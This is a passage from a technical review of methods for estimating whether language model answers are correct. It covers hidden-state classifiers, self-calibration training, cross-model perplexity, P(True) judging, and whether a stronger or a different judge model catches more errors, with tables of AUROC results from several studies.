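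This method needs no labeled answers unless the user wants to combine it with other scores or calibrate it. But it only works on multiple-choice questions, and it mainly exposes answers that depend on where they appear among the options. A model that has learned a popular falsehood may choose it in any position. The gain is also modest. If Qwen3-0.6B answered only the best-scoring half of the questions, 66.2% of its answers would be right, compared with 62.3% if entropy were used to choose the questions.

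### Reading the generator's hidden states

A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called hidden states. These may contain signs of an error that are absent from the output probabilities.

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, trained a simple classifier on the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B without changing the model. After the model answered a question, the classifier took a weighted sum of the 2,304 numbers in the model's final layer at the last token and converted it into a probability that the answer was right.

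The classifier had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.80 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and 0.57 for stated confidence. The classifier's advantage was larger among the top-scoring answers. A system that had to be right on 95% of the answers it accepted could accept 62.1% of all answers using the classifier, but only 15.4% using log-probability. The hidden states therefore helped keep confident errors out of the accepted answers.

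Alves and Vermeersch trained the classifier on about 75,000 answers that a program had marked against reference answers. Roughly 98% of the questions came from SQuAD, a reading test in which the passage contains the answer, so many of the errors were probably misreadings. Misreadings may leave different traces from false beliefs.

TruthfulQA would be a better test of false beliefs, but it supplied only 164 of the test questions. The classifier's AUROC on those was 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.70. Asking the same model to grade its own answers gave 0.66, so there is no evidence that the classifier is better at catching common misconceptions.

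On six other reading tests, the classifier's average AUROC was 0.82, still well above the 0.73 for log-probability. But the share of answers that a system could accept at 95% accuracy fell to 20.7%, even when the cutoff was reset using the correct answers. Part of this drop came from the generator's lower accuracy, which was 65% on these questions compared with 81% on the original ones.

Recalibrating a score is more useful once the score can separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The classifier ranked answers well but was badly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.22. Platt scaling reduced that to 0.006 without changing the ranking.

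### Training a model on its own P(True)

Some models are better at judging a finished answer than at stating their confidence while writing it. Hedna and colleagues propose SECL, a method that uses this difference to retrain the model as it answers questions.

The model first gives an answer and states its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9. An unchanged copy of the model then calculates P(True) for that answer and for several alternatives. This matters because models tend to accept whatever answer they are shown, as when their confidence in four competing options added up to well over 100%. SECL compares the answer $a$ with the alternatives:

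$$s(a) = \frac{P(\text{True} \mid a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_x P(\text{True} \mid x)^{1/\tau}}$$

where $x$ runs over the answer and its alternatives, and $\tau$ is a constant chosen for each model. (This follows the paper's appendix. The formula in the main text could not exceed about 0.51 with four alternatives and the values of $\tau$ used, so it is probably a misprint.)

If $s(a)$ and the stated confidence differ enough, SECL trains a small set of added weights to move the stated confidence toward $s(a)$. Each step is small. For example, if the model states 0.95 and $s(a)$ is 0.30, the new target is 0.875. To save computation, training starts only when a change in the model's entropy suggests that a new kind of question has arrived, and SECL trained on 6% to 26% of the questions.

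| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC of $s(a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.510 | 0.587 | 0.694 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.684 | 0.643 | 0.718 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 | 0.056 | 0.558 | 0.548 | 0.650 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 | 0.110 | 0.600 | 0.521 | 0.675 |

ECE fell by between 56% and 78%, but AUROC fell too in three of the four models. The calibration improvement also depended on the order of the tests. With the order reversed, ECE in Llama 3.1-8B fell only to 0.189.

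$s(a)$ detected errors better than the confidence the models learned to state. The difference was greatest on TruthfulQA, where $s(a)$ had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.82 in the three smaller models. After training, their stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.34 to 0.45, so their wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than their right ones.

Those results for $s(a)$ are the best sign in these experiments that a small model can recognize a common misconception in its own answer, but they may be too high. If the right answer always came first, as it did before Shen shuffled the options, a preference for the first position could have influenced both the answers and their scores. Llama 3.2-3B was right 54% of the time here, compared with 42% in Shen's shuffled test.

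Hedna and colleagues also compared SECL with DINCO, which combines repeated sampling with a comparison of alternative answers. DINCO had an AUROC of about 0.75 in three of the models, but its way of choosing answers made those models about 11 percentage points less accurate, so some of the errors it caught were probably errors the models would not normally have made.

SECL does not train on marked answers, but choosing its settings required them. For each model, $\tau$ was set to the value that gave $s(a)$ the lowest ECE, and calculating ECE requires knowing which answers are right. The choice mattered, since the ECE of $s(a)$ for Llama 3.2-3B was 0.065 with the best value and 0.247 with the worst.

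The four models were also selected because their $s(a)$ was better calibrated than their stated confidence. In a fifth model, Qwen2.5-3B, $s(a)$ was slightly worse calibrated at every value of $\tau$, so SECL had no better signal to train it on. Hedna (2026), in a thesis also titled *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, recommends comparing the two scores before using SECL on a new model, but that comparison also requires marked answers.

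A poor training signal can make self-scoring worse. When Hedna and colleagues replaced $s(a)$ with self-consistency, Llama 3.2-3B's ECE rose to 0.432 and its AUROC fell to 0.443. They attribute this to the overconfidence of self-consistency, but self-consistency itself had an ECE of only 0.093, so its overconfidence cannot be the whole explanation.

### Learning to predict a judge's scores

Self-Evaluation Elicitation (SEE) trains a generator to predict the scores another model would give its answers. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 as the judge, which rated answers from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

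The training alternates between two steps. In the first, the generator writes an answer and predicts its five scores, and reinforcement learning rewards it for good answers and accurate predictions. In the second, the researchers replace the predicted scores with GPT-5.4's and train the generator to produce those scores, without training it on the text of the answer.

SEE used only 160 prompts, but it went through them 15 times, and GPT-5.4 had to score the answers each time. The generator doesn't need the judge after training, but its "self-evaluation" comes partly from a stronger model.

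Zhang and colleagues argue that the model largely had this ability before training. GPT-5.4's score was among the five digits that the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base rated most likely 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. But a model that always predicted GPT-5.4's most common scores would also beat random guessing, so this result does not show that Qwen3-4B-Base could tell its good answers from its bad ones.

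Training improved the predictions, reducing the average error on one test from roughly 1.8 points to 1.3. The predictions also moved closer to the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had no part in the training, so the generator had learned more than how one judge scores.

This agreement, which the paper calls "calibration", measures how well the generator predicts a judge's scores, not how often its answers are right. The tests used open-ended requests with no single correct answer, so they do not show whether SEE catches confident errors. If GPT-5.4 makes the same mistake as the generator and gives the answer a high score for correctness, training rewards the generator for predicting that high score.

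## What is gained when a stronger model scores the answers?

A stronger judge can add knowledge that the generator lacks, but how much of it affects the score depends on the scoring method. On multiple-choice questions, the judge's perplexity separates right answers from wrong ones much better than the generator's own probabilities do. On trivia, the generator's own scores are often just as good. On maths problems, the best method is to have the judge solve the problem itself and compare the results.

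### Four ways to score an answer

Suppose a user asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and the generator answers "Alfred Wallace".

The simplest method is to give the judge the question and the answer and record the probability it assigns to each answer token. The judge processes all the tokens in one pass and generates no text. If it gives "Charles Darwin" a high probability, it will give "Alfred" a low one, and its perplexity will be high. As with self-scores, a right answer in unexpected wording may also score badly. The method also requires access to the judge's token probabilities.

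P(True) also takes one pass, and the judge answers the true-or-false question instead of the generator. The judge has to assess the answer without first working through the problem, and seeing the answer may bias it.

The judge can also answer the question itself without seeing the generator's answer, so that answer can't sway it. A program then checks whether the two answers match. This method takes longer because the judge has to write its answer token by token. The score also has only two values, match or no match, and a simple text comparison may count "Darwin" and "Charles Darwin" as different. The method doesn't work for requests such as "write a story", where two good responses will differ.

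Finally, the judge can reason about the answer in writing and then give a score. This usually takes the most computation, because the reasoning can be much longer than the answer. But it lets the judge check individual steps and assess text that has no single right answer, and it works without access to the judge's token probabilities. However, the scores tend to be coarse. When Alves and Vermeersch had Gemma-2-2B grade its own answers in a separate call, the model used only 13 distinct values for 10,705 answers. With so many ties, a system can't choose its cutoff precisely.

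### Measuring the judge's surprise

The most detailed test of judges' token probabilities comes from Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens, they define cross-model perplexity (CMP) as

$$\text{CMP}(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p_J(y_t \mid x, y_1 \dots y_{t-1})\right)$$

where $p_J$ is the judge's probability. This is the ordinary perplexity formula with another model's probabilities in it. Cross-model entropy (CME) comes from the same pass:

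$$\text{CME}(x,y) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_{v} p_J(v \mid x, y_1 \dots y_{t-1})\log p_J(v \mid x, y_1 \dots y_{t-1})$$

where $v$ runs over the judge's vocabulary. CMP measures how much the generator's particular tokens surprise the judge. CME measures how unsure the judge was at each position, whichever token the generator wrote there. If the answer is a single token, CME is the same for every possible answer, so it can only show how hard the judge finds the question.

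Gorbett and Jana used seven chat models: Gemma 3 270M, Qwen2.5 0.5B and 7B, Llama 1B and 8B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 3 7B. For each test, they formed 14 or 15 generator-judge pairs in which the judge was at least as accurate as the generator. The tests were MMLU, GSM8K and two versions of TriviaQA, one of which supplied a passage. Each test used up to 2,000 questions. The generator always chose its most probable next token, and its answers were limited to 5 tokens on MMLU, 8 on TriviaQA and 256 on GSM8K.

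The main baselines were the generator's entropy and perplexity. Comparing against them shows how much the second model adds. The others were semantic entropy over ten samples from the generator, the judge's P(True), and whether the judge's own answer matched the generator's.

On MMLU, CMP had a mean AUROC of 0.727 across the 15 pairs, compared with 0.595 for the generator's entropy and 0.607 for its perplexity. When Qwen-7B scored the answers of Qwen-0.5B, CMP reached 0.841, compared with 0.588 for the small model's entropy. Qwen-0.5B answered only 42% of the questions correctly, but the 20% of its answers with the lowest CMP were nearly all correct.

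The table gives each method's mean AUROC. It covers only pairs in which the judge's accuracy exceeded the generator's by more than 5 percentage points, so its MMLU figures differ slightly from those above.

| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA, with passage | TriviaQA, no passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's entropy | 0.586 | 0.719 | 0.774 | 0.584 |
| Generator's perplexity | 0.601 | 0.681 | 0.701 | 0.533 |
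| Generator's semantic entropy | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |
| Judge's perplexity (CMP) | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Judge's entropy (CME) | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Judge's P(True) | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Match with judge's answer | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |

Each MMLU answer is a single letter, so CMP is one over the probability that the judge assigns to that letter. CMP takes one pass and is nearly the same as having the judge answer the question and comparing the two letters, which is probably why the two methods have almost equal AUROCs.

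### On trivia, the generator's own scores are often as good

The judge's advantage mostly disappears on TriviaQA. In the 15 pairs without a passage, the generator's entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.779, compared with 0.750 for CMP and 0.738 for CME. Across both versions of the test, one of the generator's own two scores beat both CMP and CME in 12 of the 29 pairs.

A judge can still help a lot in particular cases. When Llama-8B scored Llama-1B's answers without a passage, CMP reached 0.938, compared with 0.851 for the best of the small model's own scores. But it is hard to know in advance whether to use CMP or CME. When Qwen-7B scored OLMo-7B's answers to the version with a passage, CMP was slightly worse than guessing at 0.466, while CME reached 0.843. Choosing between them would require some marked answers, which the method is meant to avoid.

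The worst result was for Mistral-7B, again scored by Qwen-7B with a passage. CMP had an AUROC of 0.421, while Mistral's own entropy reached 0.847. Gorbett and Jana attribute this result to the similarity of the two models, whose accuracies were one point apart, and suggest that both had the same gaps in knowledge.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral's own perplexity did even worse on these answers, at 0.301. A model that always writes its most probable token should have low perplexity whenever it has low entropy, so the two scores should rank answers similarly. A difference this large suggests a problem in the perplexity calculation for some models, perhaps in how the text was split into tokens.

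Oddly, Llama-8B answered 67% of the questions correctly without the passage but only 43% with it, which put it behind Llama-1B at 55%. Answers were limited to eight tokens, so Llama-8B may have started a full sentence and hit the limit before giving the answer. If so, some of its "errors" were unfinished answers, and the AUROCs partly measure how well each score detects unfinished answers.

### On maths, the judge should do its own working

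Checking whether the judge's own answer matched the generator's had an AUROC of 0.898 on GSM8K, far above CMP's 0.623. One likely reason is that CMP has the judge read the generator's working. After an early mistake, the later steps may follow correctly from it, so the judge will still assign them high probability. When the judge instead solves the problem from scratch, it isn't exposed to the mistake.

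Numeric answers also help. When a score has only two values, AUROC is the average of two rates, how often the judge matches the generator's right answers and how often it differs from the wrong ones. If these are 90% and 98%, the AUROC is 0.94. Two models that both get a maths problem wrong will rarely arrive at the same wrong number, so the second rate should be close to 100%. MMLU questions have only three wrong letters, so two wrong models match more often.

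CMP did especially badly on Gemma 270M, which solved only 5% of the GSM8K problems. With Qwen-7B as the judge, CMP's AUROC was 0.530. Gorbett and Jana attribute this to a lack of contrast for the judge to detect, since almost every answer was wrong. But AUROC doesn't depend on the share of right answers, and matching against Qwen-7B's own answers had an AUROC of 0.956 for the same generator. The problem therefore seems to be using perplexity on long solutions.

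### Does a judge's perplexity catch confident errors?

Gorbett and Jana introduce CMP as a way to catch wrong answers that the generator is confident in. As evidence, they group the answers by which of the two models was right. With Llama-8B scoring OLMo-7B's answers on MMLU, average CMP was 154 times as high when only the generator was wrong as when both models were right. The generator's entropy hardly differed between the groups.

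This is suggestive, but the group in which only the generator was wrong can include answers it was unsure about. A few extreme values can also dominate an average perplexity. A more direct test would use only answers the generator gave high probability, as Khan and T did when they reordered the answer options.

OLMo-7B comes closest to such a test. Its entropy on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.503, so its wrong answers looked just as certain as its right ones. CMP separated them with an AUROC of 0.822 with Llama-8B as the judge and 0.896 with Qwen-7B. Both judges were about the same size as OLMo but more accurate on MMLU.

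### A worked example: "1942"

In Gorbett and Jana's illustration, a user asks what year the US entered the Second World War, and Llama-8B answers "1942". The right answer is 1941. Suppose the year is a single token, the generator gives "1942" a probability of 0.9, and the judge gives it 0.02. The generator's perplexity is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and the judge's is 1/0.02, or 50, so only the judge's perplexity is high enough to suggest an error.

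CME would miss that the generator's answer differs from the judge's. If the judge gives 0.95 to "1941", 0.02 to "1942" and 0.03 to some other year, its entropy is only about 0.23, because entropy measures how concentrated the judge's probabilities are and not whether the generator gave the answer the judge favors.

Now suppose the generator writes a short sentence, which adds four tokens that both models consider likely, at 0.95 each. The judge's perplexity becomes

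$$\exp\left(\frac{-\log 0.02 - 4\log 0.95}{5}\right) = \exp\left(\frac{3.91 + 0.21}{5}\right) \approx 2.3$$

The table shows the effect of making the answer longer. The last column is for an answer with the right year, assuming the judge also gives that year 0.95.

| Length of answer | Generator, "1942" | Judge, "1942" | Judge, "1941" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 1.11 | 50 | 1.05 |
| 5 tokens | 1.06 | 2.28 | 1.05 |
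| 50 tokens | 1.05 | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The wrong year still has the higher perplexity in every row, but ordinary differences in wording can now make the gap hard to detect. A correct five-token answer in slightly unusual words, with an average probability of 0.44 per token, would also have a perplexity of about 2.3. This is one reason long answers are harder to score.

The same dilution affects self-scores. Alves and Vermeersch had Gemma-2-2B put its short answer in a separate field of a longer output. The average log-probability of the tokens in that field had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.64 for the whole output.

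Scoring only the tokens that matter doesn't always help. When Gorbett and Jana calculated CMP for just the final number in each GSM8K solution, mean AUROC across eight pairs of models fell from 0.663 to 0.618. With Qwen-7B as the judge, AUROC rose from 0.668 to 0.755 for Llama-1B but fell from 0.629 to 0.456 for Qwen-0.5B. The judge has the working in its context when it scores the final number, so it may not assign a low probability to a wrong number that follows from wrong working.

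### Why did P(True) do so badly?

In Gorbett and Jana's experiments, P(True) was near chance on three of the four tests. They attribute this to the fact that asking models directly whether an answer is right is known to be unreliable. But their results suggest that the set-up mattered too.

When Llama-8B judged answers from five generators on TriviaQA without a passage, its P(True) scores had AUROCs between 0.458 and 0.501. Matching the same generators' answers against Llama-8B's own gave AUROCs of 0.712 to 0.845. Llama-8B evidently had useful knowledge that the yes-or-no question did not draw out.

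The GSM8K figures also conflict. Eight model pairs appear in both the main comparison and a second experiment, but their mean AUROC for P(True) was about 0.625 in the first and 0.463 in the second. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

Other researchers have got much better results from P(True), including with judges of similar size. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, had five models judge one another's answers, and their own, without any extra training. Each column of the table is a judge, and each row is the model that wrote the answers:

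| Answers by | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.633 | 0.758 | 0.742 | 0.844 | 0.736 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.553 | 0.695 | 0.720 | 0.823 | 0.693 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.532 | 0.679 | 0.717 | 0.819 | 0.678 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.506 | 0.710 | 0.716 | 0.794 | 0.633 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.520 | 0.727 | 0.677 | 0.822 | 0.587 |

The choice of judge made the largest difference. Mistral-7B was close to chance on every other model's answers, while Qwen3-8B had AUROCs of about 0.8 on all of them, including those of Gemma 3 4B, which could barely judge its own answers.

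The judges also had more information to evaluate. In Xiao and colleagues' main experiments, the models' answers to MMLU questions averaged about 200 tokens and often included reasoning. A judge can look for mistakes in an explanation, but if it sees only a letter, it has to work out the answer itself in a single step.

Even so, P(True) remains sensitive to details. Another table in the same paper gives an AUROC of 0.520 for Qwen2.5-7B judging Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.679 in the table above. For Qwen2.5-7B judging itself, it gives 0.565, compared with 0.695 above.

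Models have also done well when judging their own trivia answers. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.832 for Qwen2.5-7B's P(True) on nearly 10,000 TriviaQA questions. *RePPL* (2025) reports about 0.78 for Llama-3.1-8B. But in Gorbett and Jana's tests without a passage, Qwen2.5-7B's P(True) scored only 0.577 to 0.651, even though the model was judging weaker models' answers, which should have been easier.

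Showing the model some alternatives improves P(True) further. Cao and colleagues drew eight more answers from the generator, grouped the answers by meaning, and presented one from each group as an option in a multiple-choice question, along with "None of the above". The score was the probability the model assigned to the original answer's letter. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC from 0.832 to 0.927 on TriviaQA and from 0.729 to 0.846 on Natural Questions. Changing the order of the options made almost no difference. They tested this only on models judging their own answers, but a stronger judge could use the same method.

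Self-scores were again strong on trivia in this comparison. Qwen2.5-7B's ordinary perplexity had an AUROC of 0.888, higher than that of its P(True) without alternatives.

*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) uses "P(True)" for a probability that the model states when asked about its own response, which this report calls stated confidence. The AUROC of GPT-4.1's stated confidence ranged from 0.63 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, to 0.90 on school science questions. The smaller versions did worse on the science questions, with 0.84 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-nano, but all three did about equally poorly on SimpleQA.

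These results suggest that P(True) can work well for a capable judge, especially if it is given reasoning or alternative answers. The examples in some researchers' prompts are a less likely explanation for the good results, since Kadavath and colleagues found that such examples did little to raise AUROC.

### Weak models' answers are easier to judge

Using P(True), Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better judges, and that smaller models' answers were easier to classify as right or wrong, whatever the size of the judge. Having a strong model judge a weak model's answers should therefore be the most favorable combination.

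A stronger judge may help partly because a weak model's mistakes are more obvious. This would help the judge catch careless errors and garbled text, but not necessarily a popular falsehood that it has learned too.

A stronger judge seems to do better because it is more accurate on the subject being tested. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B on graded MMLU answers to predict whether an answer was right. Qwen answered 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama answered 78.3%. On Llama's answers, Qwen's predictions had an AUROC of 0.875 and Llama's own had 0.788.

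When the researchers hid the answers and trained both models to predict from the question alone whether Llama would find it hard, the models scored almost the same, at 0.753 and 0.747. Qwen did better only when it could compare Llama's answer with its own knowledge.

This also counts against the idea that a model knows something about its own reliability that an outsider doesn't. Kadavath and colleagues did find a small advantage of that kind when they trained two models of similar ability to predict which questions each could answer. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. If the advantage is real, a moderately stronger judge can evidently overcome it.

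### Judging open-ended writing

Stories, essays and research proposals have no single right answer to match, and perplexity is a poor guide to their quality because original writing is often less predictable. Most of the evidence therefore comes from a judge's written ratings, which researchers compare with people's ratings.

When a study compares several judges, the stronger ones tend to agree more with people. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes a comparison of three judges on 200 stories. Gemini 3 Flash was closer to the human ratings than two smaller judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but agreement across the three was only fair to moderate. Factors other than capability also matter, since two leading models can differ. In *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025),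 Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched human ratings of originality and other qualities better than GPT-4o did.

*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports a more favorable result. GPT-5.1 agreed with human annotators about 72% of the time on which of two research proposals was more original, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With only about 60 comparisons, the standard error is about 6 points, so the judge was clearly better than chance, but its true rate of agreement is uncertain.

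Other results are much worse. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared human and model ratings of stories that people had written. For surprise, the rank correlation was 0.01, so the model's ratings were almost useless for predicting how surprising a reader would find a story. The correlations for seven other qualities were statistically significant but weak.

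In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), judges recognized only 3 of 150 creative pieces of writing as creative, and selected no uncreative ones. Calibration may partly explain the low count. A piece counted as creative only if the judge gave it at least 4 for both logic and originality, and the judges tended to rate plots as unoriginal. A judge that gives every piece low marks can still rank them sensibly, and the count of 3 in 150 does not test that.

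People also disagree with one another about writing, which limits how well any judge can do. The survey of story research cites a 2024 study in which ratings of creativity by GPT-4, ChatGPT and Claude 1.3 had near-zero correlations with expert ratings. The experts agreed only moderately with one another, with a score of 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. People agreed more strongly, at 0.72, on a rating scale for the psychological depth of stories. On that scale, the models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.51 with the human ones, and 0.68 for empathy.

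## Must the judge be stronger, or only different?

A judge has to be good at the task, but it doesn't have to be stronger than the generator. Models of similar ability can catch each other's mistakes because they often make different ones. But a judge that is different but inaccurate is of little use, and much of the evidence that seems to favor difference over strength doesn't separate their effects.

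### Two reasons a judge might help

Suppose a generator answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. A program accepts an answer only if the judge, working alone, gives the same one.

If a generator answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, a stronger judge might answer 80 correctly, including those same 60, and repeat the generator's wrong answers on the other 20. Another judge might also answer only 60 correctly, but which questions it gets right would be independent of which the generator gets right, and the two would never give the same wrong answer.

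| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy of accepted answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows more, shares its remaining mistakes | 60 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 75% | 0.75 |
| Knows no more, shares no mistakes | 36 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 100% | 0.80 |

These invented cases are extreme, but they show that either advantage can be enough. The equally accurate judge has the higher AUROC, although it rejects 24 right answers. However, a judge that makes different mistakes from the generator's must still have some accuracy. One that picked answers at random would make very different mistakes, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

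Most real judges are both stronger than the generator and different from it, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

### The case for strength

Song and colleagues, who measured how much accuracy rises when a model filters its own answers, also tried separate judges from the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. The gain rose with the judge's training compute when the generator was held fixed, and fell as the generator's training compute rose when the judge was held fixed. A small judge sometimes produced no gain when filtering a large generator's answers.

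They explain the second result by saying that a stronger generator's errors are harder to detect. That is plausible, but a stronger generator also has fewer errors to remove, so its gain could shrink even if its errors were just as easy to detect.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, avoided this problem by measuring the share of wrong answers that each judge rejected. They used 14 open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o as both generators and judges. The questions covered maths, general knowledge and reasoning about text. Each judge reasoned in writing before marking an answer correct or incorrect. To compare generators fairly, the researchers calculated rejection rates only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once.

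Judges rejected far fewer of the strong generators' errors than of the weak generators'. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The generator's strength had much less effect on how often judges accepted right answers. Most judges accepted them more than 70% of the time, whichever model wrote them.

This is likely because weak generators make more surface-level errors, such as contradicting themselves, while a strong generator's wrong solutions tend to be consistent throughout. When Zhou and colleagues had another model look for surface-level errors, it found fewer in the stronger generators' solutions.

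The 17% figure may partly reflect similarity between Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B, which come from the same developer. But in all three subject areas, nearly all the judges rejected fewer errors as generators got stronger, so similarity can't be the main cause.

The effect of the judge's ability depended on the problem. Zhou and colleagues defined a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it. They scored judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of right answers they accepted and the share of wrong answers they rejected. For a yes-or-no verdict, balanced accuracy equals AUROC.

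On medium problems, which the models solved 40% to 50% of the time, a judge's balanced accuracy correlated with its own ability to solve problems at above 0.9. On hard problems, which they solved 10% to 30% of the time, ability made little difference. Balanced accuracy levelled off at about 0.65 in maths, and on hard reasoning questions it fell below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Zhou and colleagues found that judges check an answer by working out their own, and that the judges' solutions were more often wrong on harder problems. When a judge rejected a right answer to a hard problem, its own solution contained a mistake 39.1% of the time. If judges work this way, a stronger judge helps most on problems that it can solve and a weaker judge can't. If neither can solve the problem, the extra ability adds little.

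The same limit showed up when GPT-4o and the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B filtered answers to maths problems. GPT-4o's advantage nearly disappeared on the easiest and hardest problems, and when the generator was strong. But in those cases neither judge raised accuracy by more than about 10 percentage points, so the weak judge was a good substitute mainly where there was little to gain from any judge.

### Why weak generators gain more

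The gain from a judge depends on how accurate the generator was to begin with. If the generator is right with probability $a$, and the judge accepts a share $t$ of right answers and rejects a share $r$ of wrong ones, then

$$\text{accuracy among accepted answers} = \frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)(1-r)}$$

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, subtract $a$ from this figure and call the result "verifier gain".

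Suppose a weak generator gets 40 of 100 answers right, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. The judge accepts 36 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so 67% of the accepted answers are right, 27 percentage points above the generator's 40%.

Now suppose a stronger generator gets 80 of 100 right, but its errors are harder to spot and the judge rejects only 20% of them. The judge accepts 72 right answers and 16 wrong ones, so accuracy among accepted answers is only 82%, up from 80% without the judge.

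Two things changed between these examples, and their effects can be separated:

| Generator's accuracy | Judge rejects 70% of errors | Judge rejects 20% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 67% (+27 points) | 43% (+3 points) |
| 80% | 92% (+12 points) | 82% (+2 points) |

The gain falls from 27 points to 12 because there are fewer errors to remove, and from 12 to 2 because the errors are harder to spot. The bottom-left cell also shows that a judge can be very useful to a strong generator if the judge can still recognize the generator's errors.

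The formula describes a system in which the generator produces new answers until the judge accepts one. Lu and colleagues tested it on 144 pairs of generators and judges, allowing up to ten attempts per question. The predicted gains tracked the actual gains, more closely with ten attempts than with three.

A good judge can bring a weak generator close to a stronger one. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Zhou and colleagues found that Gemma2-9B started 10.3 points behind Gemma2-27B, but only 2.5 points behind once GPT-4o had filtered both models' answers. The improvement was usually smaller over whole sets of questions, where filtering mostly closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weak and a strong generator.

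### Does the capability gap matter?

The capability gap is the judge's accuracy minus the generator's. If strength explains the benefit of a second model, a larger gap should make the judge's scores more informative.

Gorbett and Jana tested this with cross-model perplexity. On MMLU, the correlation between the gap and AUROC was 0.12, indistinguishable from zero with so few pairs. On TriviaQA it was 0.63, and on GSM8K it was −0.22, also not significant. They conclude that on multiple-choice questions the judge mainly needs different training, while on trivia it needs knowledge the generator lacks.

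The TriviaQA result looks sound. The rank correlation is 0.63 when the test supplies a passage, and the published results for each pair give a similar 0.61 when it doesn't.

The conclusion about MMLU is less convincing, because a large accuracy gap can come from a very weak generator rather than a good judge. Gemma 270M got 24% of the questions right, about what guessing would give. Llama-1B, which scored its answers, was 19 points more accurate, but that was still only 43%, and the AUROC was 0.564. Llama-8B separated OLMo-7B's right answers from its wrong ones well, even though it was only 5 points more accurate than OLMo-7B.

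Grouping the 15 MMLU pairs by judge gives a clearer pattern:

| Judge | Judge's accuracy | Generators it scored | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 72% | 6 | 0.79 |
| Llama-8B | 62% | 5 | 0.77 |
| OLMo-7B | 56% | 1 | 0.58 |
| Llama-1B | 43% | 2 | 0.57 |
| Qwen-0.5B | 42% | 1 | 0.57 |

Across the 15 pairs, AUROC correlates at about 0.8 with the judge's own accuracy. The three least accurate judges scored only answers from other model families, but coming from a different family did not make them useful. Five judges are too few to establish a precise relationship, but the results suggest that the judge's ability matters on MMLU, even though its lead over the generator doesn't.

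Qwen-0.5B and Llama-1B each had their answers scored by a larger model from their own family and by one from the other family. In all seven comparisons across the four tests, the judge from the generator's own family had the higher AUROC, though sometimes by almost nothing. Shared wording preferences within a family might explain this on longer answers, but they can't explain the MMLU results, where each answer was a single letter.

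### The case for a different family

Lu and colleagues found the opposite when judges reasoned in writing and gave a verdict. They tested 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems, including maths, logic puzzles and factual questions. The models judged their own answers, those of other models in the same family and those of models from other families. On average, verifier gain was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from other families.

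The main reason was that judges accepted too many wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

The researchers also measured similarity directly, by converting each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. Among judges from other families, greater similarity was also associated with a smaller gain.

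This supports choosing a different judge, but the generators' strength may account for part of the pattern. A strong model judges a strong generator when it judges itself, but a mix of strong and weak generators when it judges other families. Weak generators have more errors to remove, and their errors are easier to spot, so the average gain from judging other families would be larger even if family made no difference. Similarity between judge and generator is also tied to strength, because two strong models will often write similar solutions simply because both are right.

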